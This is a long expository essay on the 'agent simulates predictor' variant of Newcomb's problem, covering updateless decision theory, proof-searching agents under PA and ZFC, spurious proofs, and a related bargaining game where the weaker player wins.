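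This simplifies the problem in two ways. Mistrust and retaliation can't explain the outcome, because the chooser can't harm the predictor. The two parties also don't have to reason alike, whereas cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the players' similarity. The predictor in ASP can be a completely different kind of program, as long as it predicts the chooser correctly.

The loss in ASP is also larger relative to the possible gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players drop from 3 points to 1 by pursuing a gain of 1 or 2 points. In ASP, the chooser loses $999,000 by pursuing a gain of $1,000.

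### Whether the prediction depends on the choice

Some readers thought that ASP contradicted itself. To work out what the predictor does, we assume that it foresees the chooser's two-boxing, so its prediction depends on the choice. But to work out what the chooser does, we assume that the simulated predictor gives the same answer whichever choice the chooser makes.

The two assumptions are compatible. The prediction responds to the choice in the sense that if someone replaced the chooser's program with one that takes one box, the predictor would reason about the new program and make a different prediction. But any one chooser gets only one prediction, and rerunning the predictor's program always produces it. The chooser discovers this and concludes that the prediction would have been the same if it had chosen differently. Any error in the story is in that inference, and the problem can be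 consistent even if the chooser reasons badly.

In 2011, Drescher replied to a reader who had said that the predictor in ASP "is a rock" because it doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Drescher granted that it doesn't depend on the decision in the sense that UDT used, but he questioned whether that sense is the right one for making decisions, since UDT's own conclusion is not a sufficient reason to think so.

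Comparing different choosers shows how Drescher's predictor differs from a rock. Suppose someone left the opaque box empty because "two boxes" was painted on a rock. A one-boxer would get nothing and a two-boxer would get $1,000, so two-boxing would be right. With Drescher's predictor, a chooser that reliably takes one box gets $1,000,000. The two cases look the same only to a chooser that has already worked out the prediction.

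Wei Dai's definition of a logical order of decisions doesn't determine who moves first here, because each player can in effect compute the other's move. The chooser can run the predictor's program, and the predictor can analyse the chooser's program by a shortcut. The chooser treats the predictor as having moved first. If it treated itself as the first mover, it would take one box, and the predictor would foresee this and fill the box.

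Another reader argued that nothing in ASP is new. If the chooser has already made up its mind when the simulation runs, then its real decision came earlier, and asking what it should have decided then is the standard Newcomb's problem. That is a fair description of what went wrong, but UDT was supposed to make the choice that looks best from the agent's starting point without having to return to it. UDT's failure is more troubling because the right answer is obvious from an earlier point.

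### When the predictor reaches no conclusion

A different complaint is that ASP doesn't specify what the predictor does if it can't work out what the chooser will do. This gap makes no difference to the chooser in Drescher's story. That chooser takes both boxes if its simulation shows a full box, and also if it shows an empty one, so the predictor can always reach a conclusion about it. The gap matters for choosers whose decision varies with what they find. With two possible predictions and two possible choices, there are four rules a chooser might follow:

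| Chooser's rule | Correct predictions | What the chooser gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Always take one box** | "One box" | $1,000,000 |
| **Always take both boxes** | "Two boxes" | $1,000 |
| **Match the prediction** | Both | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| **Do the opposite** | Neither | $1,001,000 if the box is full, $0 if it is empty |

If the chooser always does what the predictor predicts, either prediction will be correct, and nothing in the problem favors one over the other. A chooser that always does the opposite makes every prediction false, so a predictor that only reaches correct conclusions will never reach one about what the chooser will do.

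Always taking one box is still the best of the four rules under almost any assumption about how the predictor responds to the two rules that depend on its prediction. Matching the prediction earns at most $1,000,000. Doing the opposite earns more on average only if the predictor fills the box with probability above 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. Slepnev suggested that a predictor that fails to reach a conclusion should leave the opaque box empty, in which case doing the opposite earns nothing.

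The best rule is different in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the second player does best by copying the first player's move and gets 0 if it always cooperates. Always taking one box is safe in ASP only because the predictor has nothing to gain by exploiting the chooser. So although the two problems match move by move, a chooser can't assume that the solution to one also works for the other.

Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes had already avoided a similar gap. Its predictor considers only what the chooser would do on seeing the large box full, which is definite whichever of the four rules the chooser follows. A chooser that would take one box if the large box were full and both if it were empty gets the million. A chooser that would do the reverse finds the large box empty and takes only that box. Drescher pointed out that this doesn't violate the rules of the problem,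 because the predictor never forecasts what the chooser would do on seeing the large box empty. Slepnev thought ASP might benefit from the same approach.

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that when Nozick first published Newcomb's problem, he had the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone who chooses at random. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated, as odd as a rule against reasoning with logarithms. But some such rule is unavoidable when the chooser can make every prediction false, so a formal version of ASP has to state one.

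### Contrarians and the limits of prediction

Before Nozick's paper appeared, philosophers were already arguing about choosers who do the opposite of what someone predicts. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about any difference between the available options. This person has all the predictor's information and can calculate whatever follows from it before choosing.

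Scriven argued that nobody could correctly infer the choice of a person who can work out the prediction and will do the opposite. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the person will turn left. The person can draw the same conclusion, and so will turn right. That makes the prediction false, so the information either contains a falsehood or doesn't imply a prediction. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the person can work it out without being told.

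Reproducing the prediction and then avoiding it does better than choosing at random. With *n* options, a random choice matches the prediction with probability 1/*n*, whereas this strategy never matches it. If surprising the predictor is worth *u*, the strategy therefore gains an average of *u*/*n* over random choice, or *u*/2 when there are two options.

The chooser in ASP behaves like Scriven's contrarian only when the predictor predicts one-boxing. If its simulation shows that prediction, the chooser takes both boxes, which proves the predictor wrong and gains the chooser $1,000. If the simulation shows a prediction of two-boxing, the chooser would lose $1,000 by taking only one box, so it does as predicted. By Scriven's reasoning, no predictor could correctly infer that this chooser will take one box. Two-boxing is the only prediction that stays true after the chooser discovers it, and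 that prediction leaves the opaque box empty.

David Lewis, who later compared the Prisoner's Dilemma to Newcomb's problem, replied to Scriven in 1966 in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, written with Richardson. They found a hidden assumption in Scriven's argument. The predictor must be able to do enough calculation to reach a prediction, or its failure would show nothing about prediction in principle. The person trying to avoid the prediction must be able to do enough calculation to reproduce it, or the prediction would not fail. But the amount each one needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that both could do enough calculation at once, which Lewis and Richardson called the Compatibility Premise.

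Suppose that working out what the other will do always takes twice as many steps as the other uses. If the avoider uses a million steps, the predictor needs two million. The avoider then needs four million to reproduce that prediction, and so on. For any avoider there could be a predictor powerful enough to predict it, and for any predictor there could be an avoider powerful enough to escape it, but it doesn't follow that there could be a pair in which each is powerful enough for the other. If only the predictor finishes working out what the other will do, the prediction succeeds, and if only the avoider does, the predictor has to guess.

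Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept the Compatibility Premise, and took the strange conclusion it leads to as a reason to reject it. They also considered an avoider with no limits, one that could keep calculating until it had either reproduced the prediction or established that the predictor would never finish. If such an avoider were possible, an equally unlimited predictor would be possible too. Unless the Compatibility Premise were true, the two would calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

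In ASP, both the predictor and the chooser finish their computations, though some readers had a similar worry that a chooser simulating a predictor who is predicting the chooser would never finish. The predictor needs only a short argument about the last step of the chooser's reasoning, and the chooser has more than enough computing power to then run the predictor's program, including that argument.

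This does not refute Lewis and Richardson, who rejected the premise only for an avoider, not for someone who wants money. If an avoider had the chooser's computer, the predictor's short argument would fail, because whichever prediction the predictor considered, it could prove that the avoider would do the opposite. Whether two parties can predict each other therefore depends on what they want as well as on how much they can compute. In ASP they can, because the chooser is willing to fulfil the prediction that costs it a million dollars.

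### A chooser who might be the simulation

One well-known argument for one-boxing is based on the possibility that the predictor simulates the chooser. A good enough simulation has the same thoughts as the real chooser and faces what looks like the same pair of boxes. Someone looking at the boxes can't tell whether they are the real chooser or the simulated one, and the simulated one's choice determines whether the predictor fills the real box.

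In a version of this argument published in August 2026, Neal holds that a predictor can predict a person's choice nearly perfectly only by accurately simulating the person's thoughts. If functionalism about consciousness is true, so that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation is conscious and its experience is indistinguishable from a real person's. Neal concludes that even CDT then recommends taking one box.

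Even slight doubt about being real can justify taking one box. Let *s* be the chooser's confidence that they are the simulation, and suppose that the simulated person wants the real one to be rich. Taking one box causes a gain of $1,000,000 if the chooser is simulated and a loss of $1,000 if the chooser is real. It is therefore better when *s* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *s*) × $1,000, which happens when *s* is above 1/1001, or just under 0.1%.

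None of this helps the chooser in ASP, because the predictor there doesn't simulate the chooser. It reasons about the chooser in general terms, much as someone might prove that a program will output "defect" without running it, and such a proof doesn't create a simulated chooser who could be looking at two boxes. The only simulation in the problem is the chooser's simulation of the predictor, so if either has reason to wonder whether it is being simulated, it is the predictor, which has nothing at stake.

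Neal's claim that near-perfect prediction requires simulation is about human beings, whose reasoning can go in many directions, so it does not rule out ASP's predictor. A program that follows a known rule is easier to predict. According to Neal, predicting people would also be trivial if they were all perfectly rational, because they would all make the same choice. This is one of Neal's reasons for excluding such cases from Newcomb's problem, whereas ASP depends on a chooser of this kind.

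Neal thinks a predictor that is good but not nearly perfect doesn't need to simulate the chooser. It can sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predict whatever most people in the category have chosen before. Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational in that case.

Neal discusses a 2019 story by Viger, Hefer and Viger that is close to a human version of ASP. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, interviews the contestants on a game show. The first, a single working parent of three, takes one box and wins $1,000,000. Cassandra asks the second only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

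Neal points out that the student could have worked out beforehand that the opaque box was empty. She knew what Cassandra had asked and what philosophy students usually do, so she could reproduce Cassandra's reasoning. Neal therefore denies that she faced a proper Newcomb's problem, in which nothing the chooser knows should change how accurate they expect the prediction to be, given either choice. Both of her boxes were in effect transparent, and Neal says advocates of rival decision theories widely agree that taking both boxes is rational in that version.

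By this standard, ASP stops being a Newcomb's problem as soon as the chooser's simulation finishes, because the chooser then knows that the prediction is right if it takes both boxes and wrong if it takes one. But a committed one-boxer would do better in ASP than in the student's position. Cassandra knew only the student's category, so the box would have been empty even if this student had been a committed one-boxer, and the student was right to take the $1,000. Drescher's predictor knows how the individual chooser makes decisions, so a chooser in ASP that reliably took one box would have found $1,000,000 in it, whether or not the situation counts as a Newcomb's problem.

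## Two formal versions that differ in who can compute and who can prove

In Drescher's story, the predictor relies on a high-level understanding of the chooser, while the chooser has the bigger computer. One way to make both ideas exact is to treat the two parties as programs that search for mathematical proofs. Either party can then have an advantage by checking more proofs or by starting from stronger axioms. The chooser gets $1,000,000 if it has the stronger axioms and the predictor can check more proofs, but $1,000 if they swap these advantages.

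### Agents that search for proofs

In 2010, Slepnev described a simple agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. As in Wei Dai's formulation of UDT, a world-program calls the agent's program. Here, the world-program returns the agent's payoff. Let *A* be the number of boxes the agent takes (1 or 2) and *U* the payoff in dollars. In Newcomb's problem, the world-program calls the agent once to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and again to work out the payoff. The agent has the source code of both programs and searches all proofs up to a fixed length for statements of the form "if *A* = *a*, then *U* = *u*". It then takes the action with the highest payoff it found.

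Two of these statements have short proofs: "if *A* = 1, then *U* = 1,000,000" and "if *A* = 2, then *U* = 1,000". The proofs don't depend on how the agent works, because the same program returns the same output both times. The agent therefore takes one box.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a variant called proof-based UDT. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a proof that some act leads to that payoff. It takes the first act for which it finds a proof. In ASP, it tries $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and finally $0. With no limit on proof length, it needs a halting oracle, because without one it might search forever for a proof about $1,001,000 and never move on to the next payoff. Soares and Fallenstein accept the need for an oracle because they want to define the best choice, not to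 write a practical program.

Agents of this kind have trouble reasoning about acts they won't take. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if an agent in fact takes both boxes, "if *A* = 1, then *U* = 0" and "if *A* = 1, then *U* = 1,001,000" are both true. Proofs that exploit this are called spurious proofs. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns "Low" in a problem where High yields a utility of 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Proof-based UDT may recommend Medium to this program, because the program provably never returns Medium, and so "if it returns Medium, it gets 3" is also provable.

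An agent that uses the method on its own choice is partly protected against overestimating an act. If it found a proof that an act yields more than it really does, it would take that act, which would make the "if" part of the proved statement true and the "then" part false. An agent whose axioms prove only true statements will therefore never act on such a proof.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that an agent might first find a proof of "if *A* = 1, then *U* = 0", take both boxes because of it, and so make the statement true. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a malicious proof searcher makes an agent fail by giving it a valid but spurious proof. In one remedy, the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some act, and takes that act if it finds one. *A model of UDT with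 a halting oracle* calls this playing chicken with the universe. If the axioms are sound, they then can't yield such a proof. It also helps to search from the best payoff down, so that if a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 is within reach, the agent acts on it before looking for proofs about lower payoffs.

### Peano arithmetic and ZFC

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode programs and the steps of their runs, PA can also prove statements about programs. If a program stops with a certain output, PA can always prove this with a proof that traces every step of the run, which amounts to simulating the program.

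ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is stronger than PA and is the theory mathematicians usually take as the foundation for mathematics. It proves everything about whole numbers that PA does, and it also proves that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves is true. PA can't prove its own soundness. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't even prove that it is consistent, or free of contradictions, unless it is inconsistent.

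A party that uses ZFC can therefore conclude that "if PA proves that the box is full, then the box is full" without knowing whether PA proves that the box is full. This lets it draw conclusions about a PA-based party that has far more computing power, without repeating that party's calculations.

### Slepnev's formal version of 2011

Slepnev posted ASP in 2011 with a formal version in which the parties differ in both computing power and axioms. The chooser examines all proofs up to some length *M* and takes the act with the highest proven payoff. The predictor examines only proofs up to a much smaller length *N*, and decides whether to fill the opaque box based on what it can prove about the chooser. But the predictor has an extra axiom, that the chooser's axioms are consistent.

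The predictor can reason as follows, where *X* is the unknown amount in the opaque box:

1. The chooser can check proofs long enough to trace the predictor's whole run, so it will find a proof that the opaque box contains *X*.
2. It will therefore find proofs that one-boxing yields *X* and that two-boxing yields *X* + 1,000.
3. If it still took one box, it must have found another proof, which says that one-boxing yields more than *X* + 1,000.
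4. Since it really would have taken one box, its axioms would then imply two different payoffs for the same act, which is a contradiction.
5. The chooser's axioms are consistent, so it will take both boxes.

The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the chooser gets $1,000. The predictor never has to work out *X* in this argument. It makes up for its shorter search with an axiom that the chooser lacks.

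### The lemma behind both cases

In 2015, Patrick LaVictoire, who writes as orthonormal, compared two versions in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. In each, one party can search PA proofs of any length, while the other can search ZFC proofs only up to length *N*.

Both versions rely on the same lemma. Suppose that a program always returns 1 or 2, and that ZFC has a short proof that it stops within a certain number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that **the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1**. The same is true of 2. The proof has two halves:

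- If PA proves that the program returns 1, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound.
- If the program returns 1, then PA proves that it does, because the run is finite and PA can write out every step.

The ZFC proof is short because it shows that a PA proof would exist without writing it out. If the program stops within *N* steps, the length of the ZFC proof grows roughly with the number of digits in *N*. A million has seven digits and a trillion has 13. A program that checks every proof of up to *N* symbols runs for far more than *N* steps, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with *N*. But an expression like 100^*N* is hardly longer than *N*, so the limit is still short to write in ZFC.

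LaVictoire assumed that the length of the PA proof would be proportional to the number of steps in the run. One reader pointed out that the proof may have to record the program's memory at every step. A run of *N* steps can fill about *N* cells of memory, so the proof could need about *N*² symbols. This doesn't affect the results, because the party that uses PA can use proofs of any length.

### Case 1: the chooser has stronger axioms

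The predictor searches through all PA proofs until it finds a proof that the chooser takes one box or a proof that the chooser takes both. It fills the opaque box if it finds a proof of one-boxing, and leaves it empty if it finds a proof of two-boxing or if neither proof exists.

The chooser looks through ZFC proofs of up to *N* symbols, searching from the best payoff to the worst. It takes the first act that provably yields the payoff it is looking for, or both boxes if it finds nothing. If *N* is large enough, the result follows in six steps:

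1. The chooser's search is limited, so the lemma applies to it. ZFC proves that *A* = 1 if and only if PA proves that *A* = 1.
2. The predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that *A* = 1. So ZFC proves that the box is full if and only if *A* = 1.
3. ZFC therefore has short proofs of "if *A* = 1, then *U* = 1,000,000" and "if *A* = 2, then *U* = 1,000".
4. The chooser looks for a proof that an act yields $1,001,000. If it found one, it would take that act, and ZFC could prove this by tracing the chooser's run. Together with step 3, ZFC would then prove two different payoffs. If ZFC is consistent, the chooser finds no such proof.
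5. The chooser looks for a proof that an act yields $1,000,000. For the same reason, it can't find one for two-boxing. It does find the one for one-boxing from step 3, so it takes one box.
6. The chooser's run is finite, so PA proves that *A* = 1. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box.

The chooser gets $1,000,000. LaVictoire calls this case "agent trusts predictor". When the chooser decides, it has proved that the prediction will match its choice, but it could not have worked out the prediction within its limit. A proof that the box was full would have given it a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, which step 4 rules out.

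In this case, extra computing power helps the chooser up to a point and then does no harm. If *N* is too small for the chooser to find any of the proofs it searches for, it takes both boxes by default. The predictor can prove this, so the chooser gets $1,000. Once *N* is large enough, the chooser gets $1,000,000, and raising *N* further doesn't change that, as long as *N* is finite.

### Case 2: the predictor has stronger axioms

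Now the parties exchange methods. The predictor looks through ZFC proofs of up to *N* symbols for one that settles what the chooser does. The chooser looks through PA proofs of any length, again from the best payoff to the worst, and has a halting oracle to tell it when no proof exists. For large enough *N*:

1. The predictor's search is limited, so the lemma now applies to the predictor. ZFC proves that if the box is full, PA proves that it is full, and that if the box is empty, PA proves that it is empty.
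2. Suppose the box is full. Then PA proves "if *A* = 2, then *U* = 1,001,000". The chooser can't act on a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, because it would get only $1,000,000 and PA would have proved something false. So it takes both boxes.
3. Suppose the box is empty. Then PA proves "if *A* = 2, then *U* = 1,000". The chooser can't act on a proof of any higher payoff, or on a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000, because PA would again have proved something false. So it takes both boxes.
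4. The chooser therefore takes both boxes whatever the predictor does. ZFC can prove all of this briefly, because it proves that PA is sound. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.
5. The chooser finds no proof of a payoff above $1,000. It can prove that the box is empty by tracing the predictor's run, so it finds that two-boxing yields $1,000, and takes both boxes.

The chooser gets $1,000. Steps 2 and 3 are the same dominance argument as in Drescher's informal version.

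### Longer searches and stronger axioms

The two cases have the same payoffs, the same rule for choosing and the same rule for filling the box. They differ only in which party has which advantage:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooser** | ZFC proofs up to length *N* | PA proofs of any length |
| **Predictor** | PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to length *N* |
| **What the chooser can prove before choosing** | The prediction will match its choice | The box is empty |
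| **Opaque box** | Full | Empty |
| **Chooser's act and payoff** | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 |

More steps let a party find out what the other actually does, whereas stronger axioms let it prove how the other's output relates to its own, even if it could never complete the other's calculation. Proof-based UDT compares its acts by what follows from each, so it does well when it knows how the outputs are related. Knowing the other's actual output harms it, because the prediction is then the same for both acts.

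These models also make Wei Dai's logical order of decisions more precise. In both cases, the party with stronger axioms but less computing power can treat the other's output as a response to its own, as a first mover would. Moving first is worth $999,000 to the chooser in Case 1, but nothing to the predictor in Case 2, because the predictor has no money at stake.

### A version without length limits

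*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls a fixed limit on proof length a "magic constant", because nothing in the decision problem determines what it should be. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, the agent sets its own limit. It searches until it has found at least one proof about each act. If the longest of these has length *L*, it then searches up to a much greater length, such as 10^*L*, for a proof that it won't take one of the acts.

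Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, had the idea for a version of the two cases with no length limits, and LaVictoire wrote it up. This version replaces the long and short searches with two oracles, one more powerful than the other.

The construction uses Π₁ statements, which have the form "every whole number passes this test", where a finite calculation can test any given number. "PA is consistent" is an example, because it means that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. A single counterexample would refute a Π₁ statement, but checking numbers one by one can never confirm it. A halting oracle can determine whether the statement is true by checking whether a program that searches for a counterexample would ever stop.

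PA+Π₁ is PA with every true Π₁ statement added as an axiom, so it resembles PA with access to a halting oracle. A party needs a second-level oracle to find out what this theory proves. Such an oracle answers halting questions about programs that use a halting oracle. In the new version, one party uses ZFC and an ordinary halting oracle. The other uses PA+Π₁ and a second-level oracle, so it can compute more but has weaker general principles.

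The lemma covers any statement built from Π₁ statements with "and", "or" and "not". ZFC proves that such a statement is true if and only if PA+Π₁ proves it. If PA+Π₁ proves the statement, it is true because ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ is sound. Conversely, if the statement is true, PA+Π₁ proves it, because its true Π₁ parts are axioms of PA+Π₁ and PA can refute each false part by checking a counterexample.

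This covers everything the ZFC party does, because its output depends only on which ZFC proofs exist, and "no proof of this exists" is a Π₁ statement. The earlier derivations then give the same results. The chooser takes one box if it has ZFC and the weaker oracle, and both boxes if it has PA+Π₁ and the stronger one. A finite version is also possible, in which both parties have length limits but one limit is much higher. So the contrast between the cases doesn't depend on an arbitrary limit or on giving either party impossible powers.

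### Whether two-boxing is a mistake in Case 2

A commenter on LaVictoire's post objects to treating Case 2 as a failure. The chooser's axioms don't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so two-boxing may be correct given what the chooser can know.

The chooser can trace the predictor's run and see the ZFC proof that the chooser will take both boxes. But PA doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the chooser can't conclude from this proof that it really will take both. As far as PA can show, it might still take one box. In every such case, the predictor would have been wrong and left the box empty, so the chooser would get nothing, $1,000 less than by taking both.

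The same comment still describes the result as worrying. PA proves "if *A* = 1, then *U* = 0", which leads the chooser to take both boxes, but it doesn't prove "if *A* = 1, then *U* = 1,000,000". If PA had proved that the chooser won't take one box, both statements would follow spuriously.

The objection justifies the choice as two-boxers usually do, by taking the contents of the box as given, but it doesn't remove the loss. A program that takes one box without proving anything would get $1,000,000 from the same predictor, because ZFC has a very short proof of what that program does. The chooser's limited knowledge explains why proof-based UDT takes both boxes, but a better decision rule could still earn more with the same knowledge.

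A reader of Slepnev's version called the predictor's extra axiom an arguably unfair advantage, but noted that giving the chooser a matching axiom about the predictor would make both sets of axioms inconsistent. Suppose that theory S proves T consistent, and T proves S consistent. If S contained a contradiction, T could check the proof of that contradiction step by step and so prove that S is inconsistent. But T also proves that S is consistent, so T would contain a contradiction too. S can carry out this argument itself. Since S proves that T is consistent, it can conclude that S is consistent as well. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, so S is inconsistent, and the same argument applies to T. The reader expected that without the extra axiom, the predictor would find no proof of what the chooser does.

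### What the predictor does when it finds no proof

If the predictor finds no proof, the result depends on its default, which in LaVictoire's version is to leave the opaque box empty. This default doesn't produce the bad result in Case 2, as long as *N* is large enough. Steps 2 and 3 show that the chooser takes both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the predictor finds a proof of two-boxing and never uses its default. The default is also irrelevant in Case 1, because PA can always prove what a chooser with a limited search does.

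The default matters when the predictor has too few steps, or axioms too weak, to find a proof. A chooser that can trace this predictor's run will still take both boxes. It gets $1,000 if the default is to leave the box empty, and $1,001,000 if the default is to fill it. The $1,000 payoff is the same as in Case 2 but has a different cause, because this predictor has not worked out anything about the chooser.

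One proposal was to build the default into the problem by having the predictor look only for a proof that the chooser takes one box, and predict two-boxing if it found none. Slepnev replied that a UDT chooser would still take both boxes, for the same reason as before, so the chooser's way of searching would have to change as well.

Nesov had already sketched a version in 2012 that changes both. The predictor predicts one-boxing only if it can prove it. The chooser spends a limited number of steps, *M*, looking for a proof that the predictor predicts one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it finds one. If it did find one, the predictor would have proved something false, so the chooser can't find such a proof within *M* steps if the predictor's axioms are sound. It may still be able to prove that the predictor will predict one-boxing *if* it takes one box, which it needs to prove in order to choose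 one box. The chooser would then be in much the same position as in Case 1, knowing how the prediction depends on its choice but not what the prediction is.

Slepnev asked why the predictor wouldn't foresee two-boxing. Wei Dai objected that if the predictor does predict one-boxing, a chooser that checks enough proofs must eventually find one that traces the predictor's run. Nesov answered that the chooser would find the conditional proof early and act on it before using enough steps to simulate the predictor. *M* would be very small compared with what the chooser could do. An early decision might also be simple enough for the weak predictor to foresee. Nesov had not proved that both parties would behave this way, and listed a formal proof as an open problem.

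## A bargaining game in which the weaker player takes nine dollars out of ten

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which the weaker player gains what the stronger player loses, unlike in "agent simulates predictor", where the predictor has no money at stake. A human and an agent following UDT each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human, but the human can't simulate the agent.

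The human knows little about UDT except that it is supposed to be very good at prediction. The human reasons that an agent that foresees a 9 will write 1, and so writes 9. The agent runs its simulation, finds the 9 and writes 1. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1. Soares and Fallenstein call this result uncomfortable because the better predictor loses to the worse one.

### Why the agent settles for a dollar

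If the agent knows the human will write 9, its best reply is 1, because writing 0 earns it nothing and writing 2 or more pushes the total past 10. The best reply to any number *h* is 10 − *h*, so a human who faces such an agent in effect decides how to divide the whole sum. Demanding all of it would be risky, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and so would have no reason to write 0 and leave the human the money. Writing 9 instead gives the agent a dollar to gain by keeping the total at 10.

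Proof-based UDT reaches the same answer if the human's reasoning is a program that the agent can trace. The agent can prove that the human writes 9, and therefore that writing 1 yields $1. As before, if its axioms are sound, it can't find a proof that another number yields more.

One reader of the paper doubted that UDT would behave like this, because the agent could reason that if it always wrote 5, people would have less cause to demand 9. The reply was that most people agree an ideal decision theory should reason this way, but that it is hard to write an algorithm that does. Proof-based UDT writes 1 by definition.

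The human doesn't need to do this calculation, only to know that the agent will find out the human's number and then pick the best reply to it. In the same way, the first player in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma could foresee defection from the last step of the second player's program. A participant in a later forum discussion objected that this makes the human a perfect predictor too, since the human correctly forecasts that the agent will write 1. The forecast is correct, but the human knows how the agent's number depends on the human's own, which is more useful in this game than the agent's knowledge of which number the human writes.

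### If the human is wrong

If the agent can't simulate people and writes 5 because that is the obvious guess, the numbers add up to 14 and both players get nothing. They also get nothing if the agent foresees the 9 but refuses to give in.

If the agent gives in with probability *p* and otherwise writes 5, demanding 9 earns the human 9*p* dollars on average. Demanding 5 earns $5 either way, since an agent that gives in to a 9 also replies to a 5 with a 5. The human should therefore demand 9 only if *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%.

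The agent can make a similar calculation. If it always gives in, everyone who knows this demands 9, and it gets $1 each time. If it always writes 5, it gets $5 against each opponent who expects this and demands no more than 5, and nothing against those who demand 9 anyway. Always writing 5 is better if it deters more than one opponent in five. But the rule deters only people who know about it, and the human in the story knows of UDT by hearsay.

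### Where the game comes from

Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to "Slepnev (2011)", which their reference list identifies as the LessWrong post that introduced "agent simulates predictor". LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists that post under Slepnev's pen name, cousin_it. Wei Dai later wrote that the citation looked wrong because he could find no such game in the post. As far as he knew, he was the first to come up with the game as a problem that UDT seems to handle badly.

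Slepnev did describe the game, but about six months earlier. He listed it third among the open problems he posted as cousin_it in November 2010, and called it "the stupid winner paradox". He wrote that two superintelligences dividing $10 can presumably agree on $5 each, but a human playing against one can simply demand $9. He didn't say who had thought of the game. Wei Dai's claim is plausible, because the name echoes his 2009 complaint about "stupid winners" and he and Slepnev had been discussing such problems with others on a mailing list. The game without the UDT agent is much older, and economists call it the Nash demand game.

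Wei Dai also believed that Drescher had distilled "agent simulates predictor" from this game. Drescher mentions Prisoner's Dilemmas in his comment, and they resemble that problem more closely. The dominance argument applies to both Prisoner's Dilemmas and Newcomb's boxes, but no number in the bargaining game is the best reply to every other number.

Nesov thought the game needed no explanation. He read the problem as stipulating that the weak player is a rock with "$9" written on it, so a clever opponent naturally takes the remaining dollar. Thirteen years later, Wei Dai answered that the weak player arrives at 9 by reasoning about an opponent that will simulate it and then play the best response. If the opponent were instead known to write 5 every time, a human who reasons would write 5, but the rock's number would still be 9.

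### An attempt to make it a Prisoner's Dilemma

Gram_Stone (2015), in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, tried to bring the game closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma by shrinking it. The players write numbers from 0 to 3, and get paid if the total is 3 or less. If writing 1 counts as cooperating and writing 2 as defecting, the payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
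|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **You defect** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The weaker player reasons that the predictor will answer cooperation with defection and defection with cooperation, so it defects. It gets 2 and the predictor gets 1. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability *p*, the weaker player earns 2*p* on average by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so defecting is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/2.

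The first reader to respond pointed out that this is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the right-hand column, where the other player defects, cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma defecting would earn more. The reader classed the game as Chicken, in which a driver does best to swerve if the other goes straight. Another reader thought it wasn't quite Chicken, because a driver who swerves would prefer the other to swerve too, while a cooperator here gets 1 whatever the other player does. That reader also noted that Chicken was already famous for this kind of result, since God would lose at it because he would know that his opponent was not going to swerve.

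The objection is correct. The weaker player profits in the bargaining game because the stronger player's best reply to a greedy demand is to accept the smaller share. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the best reply to defection is to defect, so a weaker player who defects against a predictor gets a payoff of 1.

This game also differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma in who loses. Two equal players who split the $10 evenly get $5 each. When one can compute the other's number, that player gets $1 and the other gets $9. The total is still $10, so the stronger player loses the $4 that the weaker player gains. The weaker player, the human, would therefore pay up to $4 to keep the bigger computer running. In the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player can compute the first player's move, both players fall from 3 to 1, so both would be better off if the bigger computer broke down.

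### Racing to commit

One reader of Gram_Stone's post asked why the agent doesn't rewrite itself as a program that always writes 9. The agent would do better against this human if the human learned of the change before choosing a demand. But any opponent can have the same idea. Both players want to come first in the logical order of decisions, so each should settle on a demand before learning the other's.

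Suppose each player either commits to demanding nine dollars without looking, or looks first and then plays the best reply, and that two players who both look agree to split the money evenly.

| | Other looks first | Other commits to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **You look first** | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| **You commit to 9** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

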